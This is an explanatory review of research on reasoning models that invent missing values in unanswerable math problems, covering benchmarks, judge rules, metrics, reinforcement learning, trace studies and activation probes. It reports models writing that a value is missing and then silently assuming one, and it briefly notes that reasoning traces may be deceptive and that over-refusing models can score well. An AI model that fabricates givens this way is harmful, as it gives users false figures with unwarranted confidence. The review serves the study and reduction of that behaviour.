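# Methods that stop reasoning models from inventing missing values in math problems

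## What a missing value does to a math problem, and how the behavior is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Much of that training uses math problems, because a program can check a numerical answer. These problems nearly always contain everything needed to solve them, but real users' questions often don't. When a problem lacks a value, a reasoning model often fabricates one and reports a confident result. Fabrication means supplying a value or condition that the problem does not give, and answering as if it did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable and still fail to decline, so not noticing the missing value does not fully explain fabrication.

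Researchers have tried to stop models from inventing missing values by adding instructions to the prompt, intervening while the model runs, and retraining it. Their results depend heavily on which test problems they chose and what they counted as declining to answer.

*Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A worker earns $3 an hour, and double at weekends. She works 5 hours each weekday. How much does she earn in a week? She earns 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 dollars on weekdays. If she works h hours on each of the two weekend days at $6 an hour, she earns another 12h dollars, so the total is 75 + 12h. The problem does not give h. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, starts by writing that it needs the weekend hours, then assumes 4 and reports $123. The missing value was 3, which gives $111. Every step after the assumption is correct, so better arithmetic would not have helped.

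### What makes a problem unanswerable

A problem is answerable when its givens support exactly one answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes this condition as |F(P, Q)| = 1, where P is the set of premises, Q is the question, and F(P, Q) is the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Removing one premise creates a missing-premise problem if the remaining set P′ no longer fixes a single answer, so that |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to any question with a context. "Unanswerable problem" is the wider term for any problem without a unique supported answer, whether a premise is missing, is ambiguous or contradicts another.

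The definition leaves some room for argument. The formula 75 + 12h follows from the premises and is unique, so the worker's problem is unanswerable only if the question requires a number. Every problem also relies on unstated facts that a solver may supply, such as that a week has five weekdays. The line between convention and invention is usually clear, but not always. Fan and colleagues print a trace in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, asked for the original price of last year's best-selling book, considers a "standard" discount of 25%. That looks like a convention, but the problem never mentions a discount.

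*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity from a missing value. It treats a problem as a set of variables, equations that link them, some known values, and a target. The problem is underspecified if the equations and known values don't determine the target. Ambiguity arises earlier, when a sentence can be translated into more than one set of equations. In the original wording of the pay problem, the worker does "5 hours during weekday", which could mean 5 hours on each weekday or 5 in total. The second reading cuts weekday pay from $75 to $15, but h is unknown under both readings.

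### Four ways to respond

A model can invent the missing hours without saying so and answer, "She earns $123." It can state an assumption and answer conditionally, as in "If she works 4 hours on each weekend day, she earns $123", or give the formula 75 + 12h. It can abstain, saying that it can't determine her weekly pay without the weekend hours. Or it can ask how many hours she works at weekends.

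Of the four responses, silent fabrication is the one that harms the person who wanted to know the pay. The conditional answer may well be the most useful, since the reader can put in the right h. But if the model writes "let's assume 4 hours" in its trace and leaves it out of the final answer, a user who reads only the answer gets a silent fabrication.

In most of this research, a final answer counts as abstention if it states that the information is insufficient, or asks for what is missing, instead of committing to a solution. Researchers disagree about whether a conditional answer also counts.

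### How researchers build the test problems

Most test problems are altered versions of ordinary ones, and the smallest change is to delete one number. Fan and colleagues' missing-premise set has 990 problems, of which 582 come from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. The researchers took GSM8K problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random, and had people remove any problems that were still solvable. Another 58 come from MATH 500, a set of competition problems. No simple rule could find a deletable premise in these, so the researchers read all 500 and deleted premises by hand. Both subsets include the original version of each altered problem.

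The other 350 are easier to recognize as unanswerable. A program generated 50 of them, which are expressions such as ln(a + b) with at least one undefined variable. The remaining 300 join the story of one elementary problem to the question of another, so that a story about cookies ends with a question about pencils. People screened these to remove any in which the story happened to fit the question. Qiu and colleagues also use deletion. They remove one sentence that contains a number, check automatically that the rest is unsolvable, and review a random sample by hand.

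Li and colleagues used a stricter check for GSM-Q, the grade-school part of QuestBench. Three annotators translated each word problem into variables and equations, and a program discarded any translation that did not reproduce the original answer. The researchers then withheld one value that the target depends on, and annotators removed the matching words from the text. This makes it certain that the equations lack a needed value. The model picks from a list of possible questions, one of which is "No questions needed". For the pay problem, the right choice would be the question about weekend hours. GSM-Q thus measures whether a model can identify the missing value from a list, which is easier than stopping unprompted.

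*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, on subjects from medicine to moral dilemmas. Its grade-school math part, GSM8K-Abstain, deletes all the text before the final question. The pay problem would become "how much does she earn weekly?", which is obviously incomplete, so a model can do well on GSM8K-Abstain and still fail to notice when only one clause is missing. In some fields, a question can still be answered after all its context is deleted. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a set of web search queries because many were answerable without any context.

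Two further sets use five kinds of damage. UMWP (Unanswerable Math Word Problem) comes from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, and SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) from Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Applied to the pay problem, the five edits would be:

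- deleting the weekend hours
- making them vague ("a few hours")
- making them impossible ("−3 hours")
- asking about somebody who is not in the story ("how much does her brother earn?")
- cutting off the question itself

Deletion accounts for 32% of UMWP's unanswerable problems and vague wording for 49%. Vague wording can also leave out a needed number, as in a problem that says Jack received "some emails" in the morning. The remaining fifth of the problems test other things, such as whether a model can spot an absurdity.

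Two annotators edited UMWP's problems by hand, and an edited problem was kept only if all three validators marked it unanswerable. UMWP pairs 2,600 unanswerable problems with 2,600 answerable ones. For SUM, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote competition problems, and two of the researchers who reviewed a random sample judged 86.93% of its edits correct. Their agreement with each other was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is understandable, because showing that an Olympiad problem has no solution can take as much mathematics as solving one. Roughly one in eight SUM training problems may therefore be broken in some trivial way or still be answerable. Training on an answerable one teaches the model to refuse a problem it could have solved. People verified the 246 problems in SUM's test set.

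### How a response gets its label

Another language model then usually judges whether each response is an abstention. Whether the answer 75 + 12h counts as one depends on the judge's instructions.

Sun and colleagues use a program instead of a judge model. It searches for stock phrases of uncertainty and for expressions that contain variables, and it counts either one as recognition of a missing value, so 75 + 12h passes. Adding the rule about expressions brought the program's labels closer to human ones for all five models they compared, which is some evidence for the rule. Fan and colleagues instruct their judge, GPT-4o, to count a formula with variables as an answer in their formula and swapped-question subsets, so 75 + 12h fails there. Song and colleagues append an instruction to every problem to reply "I don't know" if the answer is unknown. They accept only that exact phrase in the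 answer box, so a clear explanation that the weekend hours are missing fails too. Kirichenko and colleagues are the most permissive. Their judge may accept a clarifying question or an answer with enough caveats, so "Assuming 4 hours each weekend day, $123" could pass or fail.

Judges also misclassify responses. Fan and colleagues' judge reads only the last two paragraphs, so it may count a response as an answer if the model abstains and then ends with two paragraphs illustrating the case h = 4. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, against human labels. It was right 88% of the time, identified 83% of the real abstentions, and was correct in 86% of the cases it labeled as abstention. Those figures imply that it also mislabels roughly 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions. If the same error rates held everywhere, a model that abstained on 90% of unanswerable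 problems would score about 76%, and one that abstained on 10% would score about 16%, so the scores would understate the difference between good and bad models.

It is uncertain whether the error rates hold for math, because the human-labeled sample came from the general-domain datasets and from two models without special reasoning training. The judge's prompt also includes the correct label for each question, with a warning that it may be noisy, and this could bias the verdicts toward that label.

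### The measures

Detection rate is the share of missing-premise problems on which the model states in its reasoning trace that needed information is missing. Abstention rate is the share on which the model abstains in its final answer. The detection-to-abstention gap is the difference between the two rates. If a model detects the missing information in 80 out of 100 problems and abstains in 30, the gap is 50 percentage points.

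Gu and colleagues add abstention given detection, the share of detected cases that end in abstention, which here would be 30/80, or 37.5%. They calculate it by dividing the abstention rate by the detection rate, which works only if every abstention comes with a detection. To check this, they had five annotators read 200 abstaining responses, and all 200 mentioned the missing condition. A high value can mislead when detection is rare. A model that detects the gap in only 10 of 100 problems and abstains on those 10 scores 100%, even though it answers the other 90.

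Detection rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define detection differently. Gu and colleagues look for explicit recognition that something is missing or ambiguous. Fan and colleagues use a weaker criterion, in which a judge checks each paragraph of the trace for doubt, and even a passing doubt counts. They ran this procedure three times because the verdicts were unstable.

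On answerable problems the counterparts are accuracy and false abstention, the share of answerable problems that the model declines. A study that leaves them out can make a useless model look perfect. Take a test with 100 missing-premise problems and 100 answerable ones, and three invented models:

| Model | Abstention rate | False abstention | Accuracy on answerable problems | Correct behavior on all 200 | F1 for abstention |
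|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 95% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Abstains selectively | 70% | 3% | 92% | 81% | 81% |

The model that refuses everything has the highest abstention rate by a wide margin. It even scores higher than the good solver on overall correct behavior, because half of the test is unanswerable. Kirichenko et al. and Sun et al. both report F1, which combines recall (here the abstention rate) with precision (the share of abstentions that were justified). The selective model has the highest F1, but the model that refuses everything still scores 67%.

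The mix of problems matters as much as the formula. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 requests in actual use lack a value. The selective model would abstain correctly on 35 of them and wrongly on about 29 of the other 950. Nearly half of its abstentions would be mistakes, even though its false abstention rate is only 3%.

The last common measure is response length, the number of tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) in the trace and the answer together. A longer trace takes more computing time, and a model that keeps reasoning after it has noted the missing value has more chances to invent something. Qiu and colleagues measure this continued reasoning directly with the GapRatio, the share of tokens that come after the first sign of uncertainty. A model that refuses every problem writes the shortest responses, so a short response is not necessarily a good one.

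### How reinforcement learning with GRPO works

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to each problem, eight in Gu and colleagues' training. A reward function scores each response, and the algorithm compares that reward with those of the rest of the group to get the response's advantage, which is positive if it did better than the group and negative if it did worse. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in responses with a negative advantage become less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update gains by shifting a token's probability.

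Suppose the model writes eight responses to the pay problem. Two abstain and earn a reward of 1, and six invent a number and earn 0. The group average is 0.25, so before any rescaling the abstentions have an advantage of +0.75 and the fabrications have an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the model somewhat more likely to abstain on this problem. Gu et al. repeat this over about 2,400 to 3,200 prompts. Song et al. and Qiu et al. use a related algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each response's reward with a separate value model's prediction instead of a group average.

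If all eight responses fabricate a value, every reward is 0, no response beats the others, and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO can only strengthen behavior that the model already sometimes produces. Gu and colleagues' version also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response contains a correct statement that the weekend hours are missing but then uses an assumed value of 4, the update makes both the statement and the assumption less likely.

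The outcome depends most on the reward. The usual reward for math is 1 for matching the answer key and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore gets the same reward as a wrong number, while a guess is sometimes right, so the model has nothing to gain by abstaining. Song and colleagues found that refusal rates fall under this reward.

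## What reasoning traces show: models notice the gap and answer anyway

A model that reports $123 for the worker's weekly pay may have missed that the weekend hours were absent, or it may have written that they were absent and answered anyway. The final answer is the same in both cases, but the reasoning trace can show which one occurred. Several groups have therefore analyzed large numbers of traces, usually using another language model. They all found that models often write that a value is missing and then answer. Their estimates of how often this happens differ by a factor of about two, largely because they use different criteria for noticing.

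### Longer responses and early doubt

In April 2025, Fan and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with five instruction-tuned models, which are chat models without the extra training to write long traces. On 582 GSM8K problems with a number deleted, most of the reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens as on the intact originals, while the instruction-tuned models wrote slightly fewer.

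| Model | Type | Tokens, original problem | Tokens, missing premise | Ratio | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 246 | 219 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| o1 | reasoning | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
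| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |

Fan and colleagues call this overthinking. Much of the extra text repeats a cycle of returning to the question, guessing what the user meant, trying an assumption, doubting it and starting again. DeepSeek-R1 used "alternatively" about 17 times per response on the altered problems and fewer than twice on the originals. Its use of words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rose from about 4 to 45. In an extreme case, the researchers asked R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information, and it wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

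The models handled obvious flaws better. When the story was about cookies and the question about pencils, R1 abstained on 84.3% of problems and GPT-4o on 96.3%. The reasoning models did badly when a problem was missing a single number but still read like a normal exercise.

The models failed even though they usually suspected that the problems were unsolvable, at least by Fan and colleagues' measure. On the GSM8K set, their judge found doubt about solvability in 83.3% of traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (a Qwen model trained on R1's responses), 95.5% from R1, 99.6% from QwQ-32B and 100% from s1.1-32B. In R1's traces, which ran to about 54 paragraphs, doubt first appeared around the second, yet R1 abstained on only 16.5% of the problems.

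The habit spreads easily from one model to another. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. On GSM8K, its responses became longer, especially when a premise was missing, and it abstained less often. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the training themselves. But the experiment doesn't show which feature of the 50 responses caused the change. R1's general style of reasoning might have caused it even if the training problems had been complete.

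### Three ways a response can end

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* sorts responses to unanswerable problems into three outcomes. The researchers ran five reasoning models on 1,000 problems from SUM, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per response. Their prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the model to reply "I don't know" if the problem lacked information. The outcomes were:

- **Correct abstention.** One problem asks for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) without defining the operation ⊗. The response points this out and declines.
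- **Hallucinated answer.** A shopper buys an appliance in three payments of $29.98. The trace adds a $9.99 shipping charge that appears nowhere in the problem, and the response gives 6 as its final answer.
- **Cognitive fixation.** On the same ⊗ problem, another trace keeps starting again with "Wait, but the problem says", at one point noting that information may be lacking, until it runs out of tokens.

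Hallucinated answers give the user a false number, while cognitive fixation only wastes computing time. How often fixation occurs depends on the token limit. With a higher limit, some of those responses would presumably have ended in an abstention and others in an invented value.

Larger models tended to abstain more and to show both kinds of failure less often. The next table gives the rates for the unmodified models in the paper's main evaluation. Its failure column combines hallucinated answers and cognitive fixation.

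| Model | Correct abstention, SUM | Failures, SUM | Correct abstention, UMWP | Tokens on SUM, unanswerable / answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 83.1% | 30.7% | 5,088 / 3,446 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 78.9% | 47.7% | 4,878 / 3,169 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 63.0% | 49.7% | 3,820 / 2,671 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 52.8% | 80.0% | 4,411 / 4,245 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 45.8% | 82.3% | 3,713 / 3,768 |

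Some responses counted as failures on SUM may not be failures, because some of its machine-made edits leave the problem solvable. Overthinking was also weaker on SUM. The three distilled models used about one and a half times as many tokens on unanswerable problems as on answerable ones, and the two Qwen3 models used about the same number on both. SUM's problems are hard enough to need long traces anyway, the prompt gave models an alternative to answering, and the token limit cut off the longest responses. The "two to four times longer" result therefore describes easy problems with one number missing and doesn't hold for every reasoning model or test.

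The researchers also interrupted the reasoning traces of failed responses, at each "wait" in cases of fixation and at each paragraph break in hallucinated answers, and told the model to answer immediately. More than half of the fixation cases then produced a correct abstention, as did a smaller but notable share of the hallucinated answers. When asked at the same points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

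The second test gives the model a hint. Asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is, and a model may find the missing shipping charge only because it was told to look for a flaw. The first test doesn't have this weakness, but a long trace has many stopping points, each a chance to say "I don't know". The researchers also found that models said "I don't know" less often at the stopping points of failed responses than of successful ones, and with lower confidence. That fits a weak inclination to abstain better than it fits full knowledge that the model then ignores, so "err knowingly" in the paper's title is too strong.

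### How many failures follow a detection

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues measured the difference between how often models detect missing information and how often they abstain, counting only explicit recognition as detection. Before any further training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the gap in 45.3% of questions and abstained on 18.6%, a difference of 26.7 percentage points. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%, a difference of 31.8 points. Each model abstained in only about 40% of the cases it had detected. The questions came from the missing-premise set and AbstentionBench and included medicine and history, so the figures don't cover math alone.

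By the same numbers, reasoning models fail to mention the missing value more often than they mention it and answer anyway. The DeepSeek model failed to abstain on 81.4% of the questions. It had written down what was wrong on 26.7% and had not on the other 54.7%, so two-thirds of its failures came without any explicit detection. For the Qwen model, the share was about 60%. A method that only made models act on the doubts they write down would leave most of these failures in place.

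Fan and colleagues' rates of 83% to 100% suggest the opposite. The two studies use different models and questions, but the criterion for doubt probably matters most, because a judge that accepts any passing doubt will also count routine hedging. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the trace as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but its precision fell. The drop was largest for models such as s1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work, so that it expresses doubt about almost anything. Fan and colleagues' 100% for s1.1 would be much more informative alongside the rate of doubt on the original, solvable problems, which their table of suspicion rates omits.

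### When the doubt appears

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful attempt to exclude hedging. It uses a judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, to label each sentence of a trace separately. A sentence such as "the weekend hours are not given" counts as noticing the gap, but being stuck, expressing general uncertainty or planning to check for missing information does not. On unanswerable questions, the first sentence that counted came within roughly the first quarter of the trace, so about three-quarters of the reasoning followed it.

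One of the researchers labeled more than 700 sentences by hand to test the judge, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.87. That is good for classifying single sentences but less reassuring for finding the *first* sentence where a model notices the gap. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 13% of ordinary sentences. If the errors are independent, it has about an 80% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the first 12. The model might actually notice the gap much later, or never. The real false-flag rate may be lower, but any judge that looks for the first hit in a long text will tend to place it too early. Fan and colleagues' finding that doubt starts around the second paragraph is open to the same bias, even with a majority vote over three verdicts.

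In their July 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues report that a smaller share of tokens comes after the first sign of uncertainty. In one of their small Qwen models before training, this share, the GapRatio, was 0.37 on Fan and colleagues' GSM8K problems, 0.43 on the formulas and 0.63 on the swapped questions. The model correctly identified 45%, 30% and 49% of these problems, respectively, as incomplete. Small models write short responses, so there is less text to follow the doubt. The GapRatio also treats all later tokens alike, so it is high even for an ideal response that opens with "the weekend hours are missing" and then explains carefully what the user should supply. Qiu and colleagues also count "we need to know" as a sign of uncertainty, though it is a normal way to begin a problem that has all its numbers.

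### What written doubt does to the answer

Even a perfect judge could only establish what the model wrote. Suppose a trace contains "the weekend hours are not given" and, two lines later, "let's assume 4". Three explanations could produce this same trace, and they call for different remedies. The model may have detected the missing value, but its habit of answering was stronger. The first sentence may be a stock phrase that the model learned from worked solutions, with no influence on what followed. Or the model may have treated the problem as a badly worded exercise whose author expects a reasonable guess, in which case it detected the gap but misjudged what to do about it.

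Studies of reasoning traces can also undercount how often models notice a gap. A model may notice one without writing about it, and every such study will count that as a failure to detect. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves warn that the logic in reasoning traces may be deceptive.

To find out whether the written doubt affects the answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* partly does this by interrupting the model and demanding an immediate answer. This can turn a failed response into an abstention, but it doesn't show that the written doubt was the reason. A direct test would delete the sentence about the weekend hours, let the model continue, and count how often it still abstained. Classifiers that use the model's hidden activations can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of the trace.

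### People on the same kinds of problem

To test how well people notice missing values, Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 participants online and analyzed the 83 who passed an attention check. Half of the 24 questions were grade-school math from QuestBench and half were common-sense questions from AbstentionBench, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Each participant saw six questions and, for each one, chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

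Participants recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance (posterior probability 96%), but they did better on answerable ones, and the difference came from the math questions. So people, like models, lean toward answering. They spent about the same time on both kinds of question. The estimated difference was 3%, and its 95% interval excludes anything much larger than a fifth in either direction. Harder answerable math problems tended to take longer, but difficulty made no difference to the time spent on unanswerable ones, as one would expect if people stop when they notice the missing information.

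The reasoning models, from six families and between 4 and 32 billion parameters, all abstained less reliably than the participants, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed. The difference in effort between models and participants is less clear. Tsvilodub and colleagues put the probability that the models' traces were longer on unanswerable questions at 85%, which is suggestive at best. The four models they later retrained averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a 20% increase that is about the largest the human data would allow.

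The design also favored the people. Participants had seen an example of each kind of question, and the two buttons made them decide whether a question was answerable before doing anything else. The models wrote freely, and a judge classified the result. The attention check removed a third of the participants, presumably the careless ones, while the models had no comparable screening. The comparison is good evidence that these problems are not unreasonably hard to recognize, but weaker evidence that people and models reason about them differently. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the study exploratory.

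People and models made different kinds of mistakes. People who answered an unanswerable question often used their own circumstances to resolve an ambiguity, for example by naming their own country's leader when asked who the prime minister is. Models were more likely to estimate a missing number, call it typical, and calculate with it.

### Reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts

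If models learn to answer no matter what when they learn to reason, a reasoning model should abstain less often than the instruction-tuned model it came from. In one such pair from Fan and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained on 44.0% of the altered GSM8K problems, while s1.1-32B, a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning, abstained on 16.0%.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested that pair in 2025 on all of AbstentionBench, along with Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into it. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on the math and science sets, where one might expect training on such problems to help. For s1.1, accuracy on answerable questions rose, so the training had worked as intended.

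The researchers gave each trace 4,000 tokens and then forced a final answer. This cutoff is unlikely to explain why s1.1 answered instead of abstaining, even though the model averaged about 5,000 tokens on Fan and colleagues' missing-premise problems. When the researchers varied s1.1's allowance from 512 to 4,096 tokens, more reasoning improved accuracy but left abstention unchanged on GSM8K-Abstain and lowered it on UMWP. If early cutoffs were causing the fabrications, abstention should have risen with the allowance. Results for o1 at different levels of effort were mixed.

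Tsvilodub and colleagues extended the comparison to six pairs in September 2026, including two sizes of Qwen3 and models from the Olmo, Falcon, Phi and Llama families. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven by four of the six pairs. The reasoning versions showed the reverse. Their odds of handling an answerable question correctly, relative to their odds for an unanswerable one, were roughly five times those of the instruction-tuned versions (a difference of 1.67 in log-odds).

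Reading this number as a loss of abstention overstates the harm. It compares answering with abstaining, so a reasoning model that abstained as often as before but solved more of the answerable problems would also show a shift. Tsvilodub and colleagues also say that the instruction-tuned models wrote equally long responses to both kinds of question, but their interval for the difference runs from about 760 tokens fewer to 710 more, which is too wide to support that claim.

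The pairs are good evidence that common recipes for reasoning models reduce abstention, but they don't show that the reduction is inevitable. In Fan and colleagues' test, o1 abstained more often than any of the instruction-tuned models. The pairs also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitating another model's traces. Separating them would require experiments that change one thing at a time.

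### Scores for frontier models

Most of the traces above come from small open models or models released by early 2025. For more capable systems, the evidence is mainly scores rather than traces. Gu and colleagues reported in May 2026 that a group of closed and open models, all highly accurate on solvable questions, abstained on 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed results the same month in *SOOHAK*, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. They rejected some of the problems they collected from mathematicians because of contradictions, missing assumptions or non-unique answers, and kept 99 of the rejected problems as a refusal test. A response passes only if it identifies what is wrong with the problem. A specific answer fails, and so does a refusal that doesn't address the mathematics.

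Each model answered every problem three times. The table gives each model's average score on the flawed problems, the share of those problems it diagnosed at least once, and its average score on the benchmark's 340 hard but valid problems. All scores date from May 2026.

| Model | Flawed problems, average | Flawed problems, at least once in three | Valid hard problems, average |
|---|---|---|---|
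| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41.1% | 55.6% | 18.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% | 47.5% | 18.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0% | 42.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6% | 35.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

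No model's average reached 50%, and models that were better at solving hard problems were not reliably better at rejecting flawed ones. GLM-5 came first on the flawed problems and ninth on the valid ones. With only 99 problems, the order of the top six could easily change in a repeat. The difference between the two refusal columns is more informative than the ranking. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in nearly three-quarters of the problems but in only about half of its individual responses, so it often identified the flaw in one attempt and answered the same problem in another, and a user normally sees only one attempt.

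These percentages are not comparable with those for grade-school problems, because spotting a missing assumption in research mathematics can take expertise and the set includes contradictions as well as missing information. Son and colleagues also do not report how often models wrongly declined to answer the valid problems. By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released newer generations of models than those in the table.

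More computation helped with the valid problems but not clearly with the flawed ones. Son and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high reasoning effort, then also raised its limit to 81,920 tokens. The share of valid problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5% and then 29.7%. On the flawed problems, the share went from 60.6% to 52.5% and then 55.6%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking improved on the flawed problems with the longer limit, from 5.1% to 9.1%, but that is a difference of only four problems.

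## What probes of the model's internal state show

A model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes for each token, may indicate that a value is missing even when its reasoning trace does not. Researchers test for this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the problem from these activations. Probes separate answerable from unanswerable math problems well, even when the model goes on to invent a value. But a probe can succeed by picking up something else about the problem, so it is much less clear that the activations encode the fact that a value is missing. Even if they do, the model may not use that information.

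### How a linear probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, often a few thousand, for that token. To find out whether these vectors differ between problems like the worker's pay with and without the weekend hours, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on many answerable and unanswerable problems and save the vector x for a sample of tokens at each layer.
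2. Label every vector 1 if its problem is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable, whatever the model replied.
3. Fit a vector of weights w so that p = sigmoid(w·x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) comes close to the label. The model itself stays unchanged.
4. Repeat this for each layer and keep the layer whose probe does best on a separate set of validation problems.
5. Average p over the tokens of a trace to get one estimate per problem.
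6. Test the probe on new problems.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activation vector points along the direction defined by the weights. This calculation is too simple to solve the math problem, so high accuracy suggests that the activations already contain the information in a simple form.

Step 6 requires testing the probe on new problems, not just on new tokens from the problems used to train it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes that the states within one reasoning chain are strongly correlated, so it keeps every part of a test chain out of the probes' training data. Otherwise a probe could score well by recognizing the problem.

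### Accuracy on unanswerable math problems

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM and validated them on another 200. It sampled 1,000 activations from each trace, giving four million training vectors per layer. These vectors come from only 4,000 different problems, and all the vectors from one trace share a label.

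When the probe's output was averaged over all tokens up to a given point in the trace, accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on, and for most of the five models it exceeded 0.8 by the end. An average over more tokens is less noisy, so accuracy could rise even if each token carried the same amount of information. Later tokens may also follow a sentence such as "the weekend hours are not given", in which case the probe may only be picking up what the model has already written. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model gradually works out what is wrong.

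The next table gives results for complete traces. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random unanswerable problem above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column comes from a test in which the researchers interrupted the model.

| Model | Best layer | AUROC, SUM | AUROC, UMWP | "I don't know" when interrupted, SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22 | 0.879 | 0.871 | 30.1% |
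| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 | 0.912 | 0.926 | 24.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30 | 0.908 | 0.930 | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 0.936 | 0.970 | 57.8% |

The activations distinguish unanswerable problems even when the model fails to abstain. The average scores include problems on which the model abstained correctly, where a probe would be expected to succeed, but these are too few to explain the results. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 16.9% of SUM's unanswerable problems. Even if the probe ranked all of those perfectly, it would need an AUROC of about 0.85 on the remaining unanswerable problems to reach 0.879 overall. The same calculation, which assumes that the researchers scored the probes and the abstentions on the same responses, gives at least 0.85 for each of the other four models.

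Because the probes had trained only on SUM, their results on UMWP show that they can't have relied entirely on o3-mini's style of editing. Trace length is also unlikely to explain the two Qwen3 models' scores, which were the highest even though these models wrote traces of about the same length for both kinds of SUM problem.

### Interrupting the model and measuring its confidence

The researchers compared the probe's estimate with the model's own answer at the same moment. They interrupted traces when the estimate crossed the threshold that triggers their method's intervention. Before intervening, they inserted the words "Final Answer" and an open answer box for the model to fill. The five models wrote "I don't know" on 24.5% to 57.8% of SUM questions. So the probe had often classified a problem as unanswerable when the model, made to answer at once, still gave a solution.

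One explanation is that the model has the information but doesn't use it. Another is that the probe, trained on 4,000 labeled problems, learned to combine weak evidence that the model never learned to combine. Both could be true, and probe accuracy isn't enough to distinguish them.

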